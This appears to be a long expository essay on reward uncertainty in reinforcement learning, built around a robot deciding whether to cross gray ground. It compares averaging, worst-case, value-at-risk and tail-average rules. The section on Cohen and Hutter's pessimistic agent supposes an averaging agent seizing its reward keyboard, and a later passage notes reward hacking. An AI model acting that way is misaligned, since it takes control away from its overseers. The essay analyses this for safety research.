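# How pessimistic an AI agent should be about its own uncertain objectives

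## An agent that is unsure of its own reward function

Reinforcement learning is a method for building agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, that learn to act in ways that earn a high total score. A reward function scores what happens, and it is meant to give higher totals when the agent serves its purpose better. Most of the theory assumes that this function is known and correct, and studies how to earn as much as possible under it. In practice, people write reward functions by hand and leave things out, or a program infers them from examples and ratings that fit more than one function. The agent then has several candidate reward functions, each with some probability of being correct, and has to act before anyone settles which one is right.

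An agent that is unsure of its reward function can act on the average of the candidate reward functions, guard against the worst of them, or do something in between. The level of pessimism is the number that sets where in between. Bank regulators, who face a related problem with trading losses, have set their level by rule since the 1990s, but designers of AI agents have no such rule.

### Reward functions, policies and hypotheses

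The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward function as a rule that assigns a number to every transition, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The value of a policy π under a reward function r, written v(π, r), is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce.

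When an agent has a single known reward function, the best policy is the one with the highest value. When the agent is unsure which reward function is the true one, each candidate is called a reward hypothesis. The agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability and multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

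*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) carries out this calculation for a language model. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The evidence consists of pairs of completions, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the same model before that training. The more the first completion's reward exceeds the second's, the more likely the first is to be preferred. A wide posterior over the weights means many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

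A smaller example comes from Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. A robot has to reach a goal, and some gray ground lies in the way. The ground could be grass that is easy to drive over, but the grass could also hide mud or holes. All of the robot's doubt sits in one number b, the gain from crossing:

| Gain from crossing (b) | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
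|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each column is a reward hypothesis. (The printed reward formula subtracts b, which would make a positive b a loss. But according to the accompanying text, crossing is favourable on average because the mean of b is +5, so b has to be a gain.) In the original task, a longer path also reduces the reward, but this example assumes for simplicity that going round is worth exactly 0.

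### Why the evidence leaves several hypotheses standing

More data of the same kind often would not help the agent choose among the five values of b that are still possible, though sometimes a shortage of data is the only problem.

Skalse and colleagues point out that if two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the data have the same distribution under both rewards, so no estimator that uses only those data can separate them. The note traces the result to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar on how economists infer preferences from choices.

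One way to build such a pair is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the two reward functions can look entirely different and still have the same optimal policy.

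This kind of ambiguity does not always matter. Under the test in Skalse and colleagues, it is harmless if all reward functions that agree on the data also agree on what the designer wants to compute from them. When the designer wants to find a best policy, ambiguity from shaping passes this test, but ambiguity about the gray ground fails it, because b = 50 and b = −500 can agree on every demonstration in which the gray ground never came up and still lead to opposite choices when it does.

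Even harmless shaping can mislead a pessimistic agent, because pessimism compares totals across hypotheses. Suppose shaping takes 1,000 off both options under the hypothesis b = 50. Crossing is then worth −950 and going round −1,000, so crossing is still better by 50 under that hypothesis. But that hypothesis is now the worst one for both options, so a robot that guards against the worst case will now cross. Shaping lowers the average value of both options by the same amount, so it doesn't change which has the higher average. Somebody therefore has to put the hypotheses on a common scale before a pessimistic rule means much.

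Ratings and comparisons leave similar gaps. In another task, Javed and colleagues gave a simulated robot three comparisons between pairs of driving runs, to teach it to pick up trash and stay off gray ground. Many weightings of the three features (gray ground, white ground, trash) reproduce all three comparisons. Time on white ground also correlated with which runs were better, though it wasn't the reason they were better. In a robot arm task, no demonstration entered a certain region of the table, so there was no evidence about whether entering it was good or bad, and the inferred weight on that region ranged from −1 to +1.

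Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a hand-written reward is only one more observation about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet grass and dirt paths. The reward works when she tests it on both, but the robot later meets lava, where her reward gives no useful guidance. Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. The robot can then use the written reward to infer a posterior over the true one. Because Alice's tests included no lava, a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot cannot tell from the written reward which one she wants.

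Sometimes an agent has no probabilities, only a list of the reward functions that remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call this list the feasible set in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the evidence is that an expert's policy was optimal, the feasible set contains every reward function under which that policy is optimal. Each further piece of evidence shrinks the set. They find that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward function. For the gray ground, that would mean picking one column and ignoring the other four.

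Much the same happens with language models. Developers commonly train them on human feedback. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and supplies the reward. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), most reward models give each answer a single number and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), this training also rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages an assistant from hedging or asking what the user meant.

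Their alternative is the assistance game, in which assistant and user share one reward function and only the user knows it at the start. In their Minecraft version, the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. It infers the plan, out of more than 10^400 possibilities, from what the user does. An assistant can also ask questions, but these take up the user's time, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes its assistant for the user's effort in reading and answering them. Some doubt therefore usually remains when the agent has to act.

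### Uncertain objectives and uncertain outcomes

An agent that knows its reward function perfectly still faces risk, because the same action can have different outcomes, as when a robot's wheels slip. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) call this aleatory uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance. They focus mainly on ignorance of how the environment responds to actions, while Javed and colleagues also use "epistemic" for ignorance of the objective itself.

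For a fixed reward function r, the value v(π, r) already averages over slips and other accidents. A rule for uncertain objectives therefore deals only with how v varies across the hypotheses about r.

The difference matters when the robot crosses the gray ground many times. Suppose first that the robot knows its reward function and the gray ground is a lottery, with a fresh draw from the five values at every crossing. After 10,000 crossings the expected total is 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 12,000, so an overall loss is very unlikely. Now suppose that one of the five values is the true one and applies at every crossing. The expected total is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that the total is −5,000,000, and more crossings don't reduce that chance. A designer who treats the second case like the first will wrongly expect bad luck to average out.

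The original story partly mixes uncertainty about the reward with uncertainty about the world, since whether there is a hole under the grass is a fact about the world. In a purer version, the robot could predict exactly what its wheels would do to the gray ground but would not know how much its owner minded. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but the robot would have to resolve its uncertainty differently. It can discover a hole by driving into it, but driving across the owner's new lawn teaches it nothing about the owner's wishes unless somebody tells it.

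This limits how far results about uncertain environments carry over to uncertain objectives. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) study an agent that is pessimistic about unknown transition probabilities. They prove that its underestimate of the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so the agent becomes less cautious as it gains experience. An agent that is unsure of its objective becomes less cautious only if new evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses about its reward, which demonstrations on white ground never do.

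An uncertain objective does not automatically call for caution. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy by drawing several answers, scoring the set by its best member under each candidate reward, and averaging over the candidates. If m equally likely reward functions each favour a different answer, the best policy gives each answer probability 1/m. This optimistic rule makes sense when extra attempts are easy to make, but not when a failure rules out another attempt, as when a robot gets stuck in a hole.

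### What the rules recommend on the gray ground

The plain average of b is 0.05 × (−500) + 0.05 × (−40) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = +5, so a robot that goes by the average would cross. A robot that uses the worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the policy with the highest value under that policy's least favourable hypothesis. Crossing scores −500 by that rule and going round scores 0, so the robot goes round.

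Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. At 95% confidence, it is the largest number that the gain reaches or exceeds with probability at least 95%. The chance of −40 or better is exactly 95%, so VaR is −40. It would still be −40 if the gain under the worst hypothesis were −5,000,000, because VaR doesn't depend on how large the losses in the worst 5% are.

The tail average, which the literature calls conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, is the average over the worst share q of the probability, counted from the worst hypothesis up. For q = 10%, the tail contains the hypotheses worth −500 and −40, so the average is (−25 − 2)/0.10 = −270. Widening the tail to 30% adds the hypothesis worth 0, which gives −27/0.30 = −90. Widening it to 60% adds the hypothesis worth 40, which gives (−27 + 12)/0.60 = −25.

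| Rule | Value of crossing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +5 | cross |
| Worst case | −500 | go round |
| VaR at 95% | −40 | go round |
| Tail average, q = 5% | −500 | go round |
| Tail average, q = 10% | −270 | go round |
| Tail average, q = 30% | −90 | go round |
| Tail average, q = 60% | −25 | go round |

Two cautious rules can also lead to different choices at the same level. With a tail of 30%, VaR is +40, which favors crossing, while the tail average is −90, which favors not crossing.

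Textbooks often define the tail average as the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR, which works for smooth distributions but gives the wrong answer here. At 95%, that definition would include the −40 along with the −500 and give −270 instead of −500. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), whose method Javed and colleagues extend, uses a formula that also works for a short list of hypotheses: the maximum, over all numbers σ, of σ minus 1/q times the average shortfall below σ. With q = 5% and σ = −40, the average shortfall is 0.05 × 460 = 23, and the formula gives −40 − 23/0.05 = −500.

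### The numbers that set the level

The tail share q is one way to state the level of pessimism, and a smaller q is more pessimistic. Banks and most papers instead state the confidence level alpha, equal to 1 − q, so an alpha of 97.5% means a tail of 2.5%. Brown and colleagues use alpha in this sense, as do Wang and Zhou.

Other papers use alpha for the tail share instead of the confidence level. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), for example, alpha = 1 is plain averaging and smaller values are more cautious. Confusing the two definitions would change the robot's decision on the gray ground. With alpha = 0.95, the value of crossing is −500 if alpha is the confidence level, but about +2.6 if it is the tail share, so the robot would drive across.

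The mixing weight lambda blends the two approaches by scoring an action as lambda times its plain average plus (1 − lambda) times its tail average. At lambda = 1 there is no pessimism, and at lambda = 0 only the tail counts. The effect of lambda depends on q. With lambda = 0.9 and q = 60%, crossing is worth 4.5 − 2.5 = +2 and the robot crosses. With the same lambda and q = 5%, crossing is worth 4.5 − 50 = −45.5. A third method, the variance penalty, subtracts k times the variance across the hypotheses from the average. The variance of b is about 14,000, so even k = 0.001 subtracts 14 from an average of 5.

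The mathematics works for any of these settings but provides no basis for choosing among them. Brown and colleagues say that typical values of alpha for risk-sensitive uses lie between 0.9 and 1, and leave the choice to a "user specific risk tolerance". They compare a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should clearly be much more careful, but the comparison does not produce a figure for either machine. It also leaves open who counts as the user, when the car's buyer, its manufacturer and the pedestrian in front of it may tolerate quite different risks.

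## Whether to be pessimistic at all

The right amount of pessimism could be none, as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's basic rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. A robot that follows this rule crosses the gray ground because the average gain is +5. A robot that goes round gives up that gain and gets nothing in return.

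### The case for plain averaging

The argument has four steps:

1. Give every outcome a number for how good or bad it is, all things considered. If a ruined lawn is ten times as bad as a quick crossing is good, the numbers should be −500 and +50.
2. Give every hypothesis the probability that the evidence supports.
3. Multiply and add. The 5% chance of −500 takes 25 points off the average, as much as a 50% chance of gaining 50 would add. The disaster has now counted in full.
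4. Subtracting anything more for the same disaster counts it twice. A designer who still finds the crossing too dangerous must believe that the loss is worse than −500 or likelier than 5%, and should correct that number instead.

The theory therefore allows for caution, but only in the values assigned to outcomes. Suppose −500 represents a repair bill that the owner cannot easily pay. The harm to the owner is then greater than the bill, so the entry in the table should be more negative. At −600 the average gain from crossing is zero, and below that a robot that chooses by the average goes round.

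This argument depends on having the right probabilities as well as the right scale. On the gray ground, a small error in the probabilities can change the answer. If the chance of the worst hypothesis is 6% instead of 5%, and the other four keep their proportions, the average falls just below zero. Nobody can estimate the probabilities that accurately from a few demonstrations. But inaccuracy alone is no reason for caution, since the true chance could just as well be 4%. A defender of averaging can accept that the numbers are rough and still ask why the errors should lean towards optimism.

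### Why the best-looking option disappoints

One reason to be pessimistic is that picking the best-looking option favors overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. For example, an analyst might estimate three options that are all worth 0, each with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the chosen option will look 0.85 better than it is on average. With ten options, the average gap is 1.54.

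Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if estimates are unbiased, the estimate of the option that looks best will, on average, equal or exceed its true value. That option has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that really is best, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the really best option. For the really best option, this difference averages zero, so for the option that looks best it averages zero or more.

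The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Shared errors also shrink the effect, because when one mistake raises or lowers all the estimates together, choosing the highest estimate does not select for that mistake. An agent that searches through thousands of policies has far more than ten options, but many of those policies cross the same gray ground, so their estimates share the same mistake about it.

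An agent can overestimate the value of its options and still choose well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the naive estimate of the total is too high but the choices themselves may be fine. If every estimate is equally noisy, the best-looking option is still the best bet. The choice suffers when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

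Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by treating it as evidence and combining it with a prior. In the simplest case, the true values follow a bell curve around some prior mean. The corrected estimate is then a weighted average of the raw estimate and that mean, and the weight on the raw estimate is 1/(1 + (error spread/true spread)²). Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the true values have a spread of 1. An option with an estimate of 1 and an error spread of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 and a corrected value of 0.8. An option with an estimate of 3 and an error spread of 2 gets a weight of 0.2 and a corrected value of 0.6. The correction reverses the ranking of the two options, and the chosen option's true value no longer falls short of its estimate on average.

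Correcting for the optimizer's curse means shrinking estimates towards a prior mean. If that mean is zero, the correction raises an estimate of −3 and lowers an estimate of +3, whereas a pessimistic rule lowers both. The curse is therefore a reason to compute expected values more accurately. An agent with a sound posterior over reward functions already makes this correction, because a posterior combines evidence with a prior. The curse returns when a program approximates the posterior from a few samples, or when the agent relies on a single raw estimate from a reward model.

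The optimizer's curse also returns when the prior is wrong. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian repair by asking where the probability distributions come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing between charitable projects, goes further, arguing that such repairs are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. That objection is weakest for familiar choices, where past errors give some idea of the spread, and strongest for things the designer never thought about.

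### The lava problem

Alice's robot is in that position when it meets lava. Her tests contained no lava, so if the prior over lava's weight is symmetric around zero, the posterior is too, and the average weight is about zero.

Suppose a lava square is worth −10, 0 or +10 points, each with probability one third, and going around it loses 2 points. A robot that maximizes its average reward drives into the lava, because that route averages 0 and the detour is worth −2. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −10 with −2 and takes the detour. The first robot would do the same if it were certain the lava was worth 0 because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, planning for the average over reward functions is the same as planning with one average reward function. They therefore draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and have the robot plan for the worst of them.

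"Inverse Reward Design" tested a worst-case planner on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements per square. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into lava, while the worst-case planner mostly avoided it. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

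A defender of averaging can reasonably reply that the prior is at fault. Things that a designer forgot to mention are probably harmful to drive through more often than beneficial. If the chance of −10 rises to one half and the chance of +10 falls to one sixth, lava's average value is about −3.3, and the averaging robot also goes around it. The lava example therefore shows that averaging is dangerous when someone chose the prior for convenience. Many priors in practice are chosen this way, including the bell curves centred on zero that researchers commonly put on reward weights.

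Worst-case planning also depends on where zero falls on each hypothesis's scale, as the shaping example showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if one of two actions scores 0 under every hypothesis, the robot will choose the other only if it scores above 0 under all of them.

The researchers compared several choices of what should score 0. If the starting position scores 0, an unsure robot tends to stay where it is. If the average behaviour from training scores 0, it tends to do what it would have done in training. The second choice worked best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. A worst-case rule is therefore cautious relative to some default, so somebody has to pick a default that is safe.

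The method also can't distinguish an unfamiliar danger, such as lava, from an unfamiliar benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one.

### Caution as a matter of principle

The objections so far dispute the numbers used in expected utility calculations. Other critics reject the theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion article on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to expected utility theory. Two of them, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, matter here.

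People often prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a formal rule. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions and scores each action by its lowest average value under any of them. Suppose the robot knows only that the chance of the worst gray-ground hypothesis lies between 2% and 8%. Crossing then has an average value of +21 at 2% and −11 at 8%, so the robot scores it at −11 and goes round. This rule is much milder than judging crossing by the worst hypothesis alone, which gives −500.

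An averaging robot would treat 2% and 8% as equally likely, arrive at 5% and cross. The disagreement is about whether the evidence supports that midpoint. If the robot's designer has a record of similar cases, it may well do so. If 5% is only the middle of a guessed range, the average of +5 is no better supported than −11 or +21, and a preference for the safe route looks reasonable, especially when the loss would be permanent.

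The philosopher Lara Buchak allows caution even when the probabilities are exact. In her risk-weighted expected utility, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on its rank among the possible outcomes. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out the formula. Start with the worst outcome, then climb through the outcomes in order, and add each improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. For the gray ground this gives

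−500 + 0.95 × 460 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = +5,

which is the ordinary average in another form. Buchak then applies a function r to each probability. It has to rise continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, nothing changes. If r(p) = p², the chances of improvement count for less, and crossing is worth about −31. Even r(p) = p^1.2 is enough to turn the robot round, with a value of about −3.

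Buchak's theory permits this caution but doesn't require it. According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary. The function r describes a particular person's attitude to risk, so it can justify making a robot cautious only once somebody has decided whose attitude the robot should have.

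### An agent that avoids anything new

The strongest formal result in favour of pessimism concerns disasters that nobody has described. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an ideal agent with a list of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst average return across the kept models is highest. With a larger β, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.

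The agent also has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. If that value exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

The main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. With a probability that approaches 1 as the agent's level of pessimism, β, approaches 1, the agent is never the first to cause E, though the mentor might be. The proof uses a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once E happens. Until then, the copy fits the observations exactly as well as the true world does, so no evidence can rule it out. If β is large enough, the copy is among the models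 the agent keeps, and any plan that starts with E is worth zero under it. The agent then finds another plan or hands over to the mentor.

The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of that copy. If that prior is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 99.999999%. More complicated events tend to have smaller priors and need a β still closer to 1. A long period in which only the mentor acts can help, because it concentrates probability on models close to the truth before the agent takes over.

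Cohen and Hutter apply pessimism informally to uncertain objectives. Suppose an agent has two models of its reward. In one, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In the other, it depends on what somebody types at a certain keyboard. An agent that averages over the models could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models leaves the keyboard alone, because seizing it would be worth little if reward depends on the operators' satisfaction.

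In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it calls on the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, even though one gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

The agent has serious limitations, however. Nobody could run it with a rich set of models, because the calculation is intractable. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. The agent's list of models has to include the true world, and a list of reward hypotheses can easily leave out the true one. The theorem also covers every new event of the kind it describes, so the agent avoids new cures as well as new disasters. In a 2020 forum post about the work, Cohen writes that he does not know how useful the agent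 would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust.

His doubt is that pessimism could paralyze the agent. With enough models on the list, every action leads to ruin under at least one of them. Every action then has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent hands every decision to its mentor. Without a mentor, a worst-case rule has to choose among ruinous actions, and its choice depends on remote possibilities. Suppose the gray-ground robot has one more hypothesis, with a probability of one in a thousand, under which going round destroys a flower bed worth 600 points. The average value of going round drops by only 0.6. But the worst case is now −600 for going round and about −500 for crossing, so the worst-case robot drives over the lawn. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

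### Asking instead of hedging

Often the robot can ask the owner about the gray ground. If the owner knows the answer, the robot crosses when b is positive and goes round otherwise. The average value of asking is 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 32, minus the points lost by asking. Asking therefore beats crossing if it loses fewer than 27 points, and beats going round if it loses fewer than 32. The robot can also use the answer on every later trip, so a question that isn't worth asking for a single trip may be worth asking for a year of trips.

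An averaging robot sees the value of asking only if it keeps its whole posterior. If its designer replaces the five hypotheses with their mean, the robot acts as though b were certainly +5 and has no reason to ask. This replacement is harmless when crossing and going round are the only options.

Pessimism can remove the reason too, as a question that costs 2 points shows:

| Option | Average | Tail average, q = 10% |
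|---|---|---|
| Cross | +5 | −270 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then choose | +30 | −2 |

In the worst tenth of cases, the robot loses 2 points by asking, the owner says no, and the robot goes round anyway. A robot that judges every option by its tail average will therefore go round without asking, however small the penalty for asking. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because it judges its own plans pessimistically but not the mentor's. A designer who wants a cautious robot to ask questions needs some similar exception.

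Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study the choice as a game in which the robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is fully rational. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. On the gray ground, an owner who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time lowers the value of asking from 32 to about 26, still far better than 5.

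Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that he would never have taken himself. It can therefore be safer for the agent to ask "What would you do here?" than "May I do this?". Some decisions leave no time to ask, as when a car meets an unknown object at speed. For these, the designer must choose between averaging and caution in advance. The case for caution is strongest when the prior is little more than a guess, the loss is permanent and the default action is known to be safe.

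## Building the set of reward hypotheses

A setting such as "guard against the worst 10%" has meaning only relative to a distribution, and the choice of distribution can matter more than the setting. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) gave three programs the same demonstrations on 100 small random grid maps. Each program estimated a posterior over reward functions, then chose the policy with the best tail average at q = 10% under that posterior. The researchers scored all three policies under the most accurate of the posteriors, on a scale where a random policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 100 under the true reward. The tail averages were 62.1, 49.7 and 14.0. With the most accurate posterior, removing pessimism entirely lowered the tail average only from 62.1 to 59.9.

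### Where the hypotheses come from

Many robot studies get their hypotheses from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. This requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and the usual one makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means the demonstrator is assumed to pick the better action more reliably. If one action's Q* is 0.1 higher than another's, a demonstrator with β = 10 picks it 2.7 times as often, and one with β = 100 picks it about 22,000 times as often.

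A program then takes a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward weights and works out the best behaviour under the new weights. It accepts or rejects the change using a rule that makes the walk visit each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The N stops on this walk are the hypotheses, and each gets a weight of 1/N.

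The designer has to choose β, and a lower β leaves more hypotheses plausible. Brown and colleagues used β = 10, which allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. With that value, a tail-only policy departed from the demonstration in one state of their grid-world. With a large β, the policy matched every demonstrated action. So β affects how the agent hedges, even though it is meant to describe the demonstrator.

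The random walk is slow because every step involves solving a planning problem. Faster approximations avoid this but can get the width of the posterior wrong. Bajgar and colleagues' method fits a joint bell curve to the Q-values and calculates the rewards from it. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. Those of an earlier method, AVRIL, contained it in only 52%, and their width depended heavily on a tuning constant. AVRIL produced the policy that scored 14.0. Despite its accurate intervals, the bell-curve method scored only 49.7, against 62.1 for the random walk. Bajgar and colleagues suggest this is because it fits the tail of the posterior less well than the mean.

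For language models, developers often get their hypotheses from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same preferences. Each network is one hypothesis, and developers usually weight them equally. The equal weights are a convention, because training doesn't calculate a probability for each network. How much the hypotheses differ depends on what the developers varied between networks. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. For any given task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, in both summarization and dialogue. Models from the same pretraining run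 tended to overrate the same answers.

A single network can also output a distribution. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) bases this distribution on how often people compared each behaviour. Suppose people preferred a driving run in 3 of 4 comparisons. A Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1 puts the run's chance of winning a comparison at 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 75 wins in 100 comparisons, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.04. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses another option, which is to treat only the last layer of a network as uncertain. This gives a bell curve for the reward of each answer.

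These spreads help only if they are wide where the model lacks information. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard preference training works against this, because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They suggest training on the raters' stated confidence instead.

Each hypothesis also needs to specify the rewards of all steps or answers together. Separate distributions for each are not enough, because the tail of a policy's total reward depends on how the errors are correlated. If a robot drives over 100 squares and the reward of each has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are independent and 100 when they are all the same. Uncertainty about what an owner wants mostly produces shared errors, so a method that treats the squares as independent will greatly underestimate how bad the worst outcomes could be.

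### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

Suppose that going round the gray ground loses 100 points under every hypothesis, and that the robot uses the tail average with q = 60%. Crossing is worth −25, so the robot crosses. Now multiply the worst hypothesis by ten, so that under it crossing is worth −5,000 and going round −1,000. A robot that was certain of this hypothesis would act exactly as before, since only the units have changed. A robot that is unsure changes its mind:

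| | Crossing | Going round | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, original units | +5 | −100 | cross |
| Tail average, original units | −25 | −100 | cross |
| Average, worst hypothesis × 10 | −220 | −145 | go round |
| Tail average, worst hypothesis × 10 | −400 | −175 | go round |

An inflated hypothesis also distorts an average over all the hypotheses, but the distortion is worse in a narrow tail, where fewer other hypotheses dilute it. At q = 10%, multiplying that hypothesis's rewards by ten changes the value of crossing from −270 to −2,520.

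The evidence often doesn't determine the units of reward. Multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves its best policy unchanged, so demonstrations from a perfect expert fit the original and rescaled functions equally well. Ratings can also leave the units undetermined. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + exp(−σd)), where d is the difference in reward and σ is the rater's reliability. A difference of 2 with σ = 1 gives 88%, and so does a difference of 20 with σ = 0.1. Reliable raters who see a small difference can therefore produce the same data as unreliable raters who see a large one. Liu and colleagues can separate the two cases only because they fix part of the formula for σ in advance.

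Researchers therefore normalize the hypotheses, and each method adds an assumption. Brown and colleagues scale every hypothesis so that the squares of its feature weights add up to 1, which assumes that the owner's preferences have the same overall strength under every hypothesis. A hypothesis with all its weight on gray ground then gives it a weight of −1, while one that spreads its weight equally over four features can go no lower than −0.5. The scaling makes the first hypothesis twice as severe about gray ground, regardless of how strongly the owner dislikes it.

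*MORAL* (2022), a method that learns from several demonstrators, divides each learned reward function by the size of the return that its own expert policy earns. This assumes that doing well is worth the same amount under every hypothesis. The scaling also depends on where zero is set, since an expert return near zero would make the scaled reward very large.

A common way to rescale reward models' scores is to subtract each model's mean score on a set of test answers and divide by its spread. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a rescaling of this form. The method treats the test answers as differing equally in quality under every model, so it magnifies small differences, including noise, in the scores of a model that barely distinguishes between them. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself make them safe to add up.

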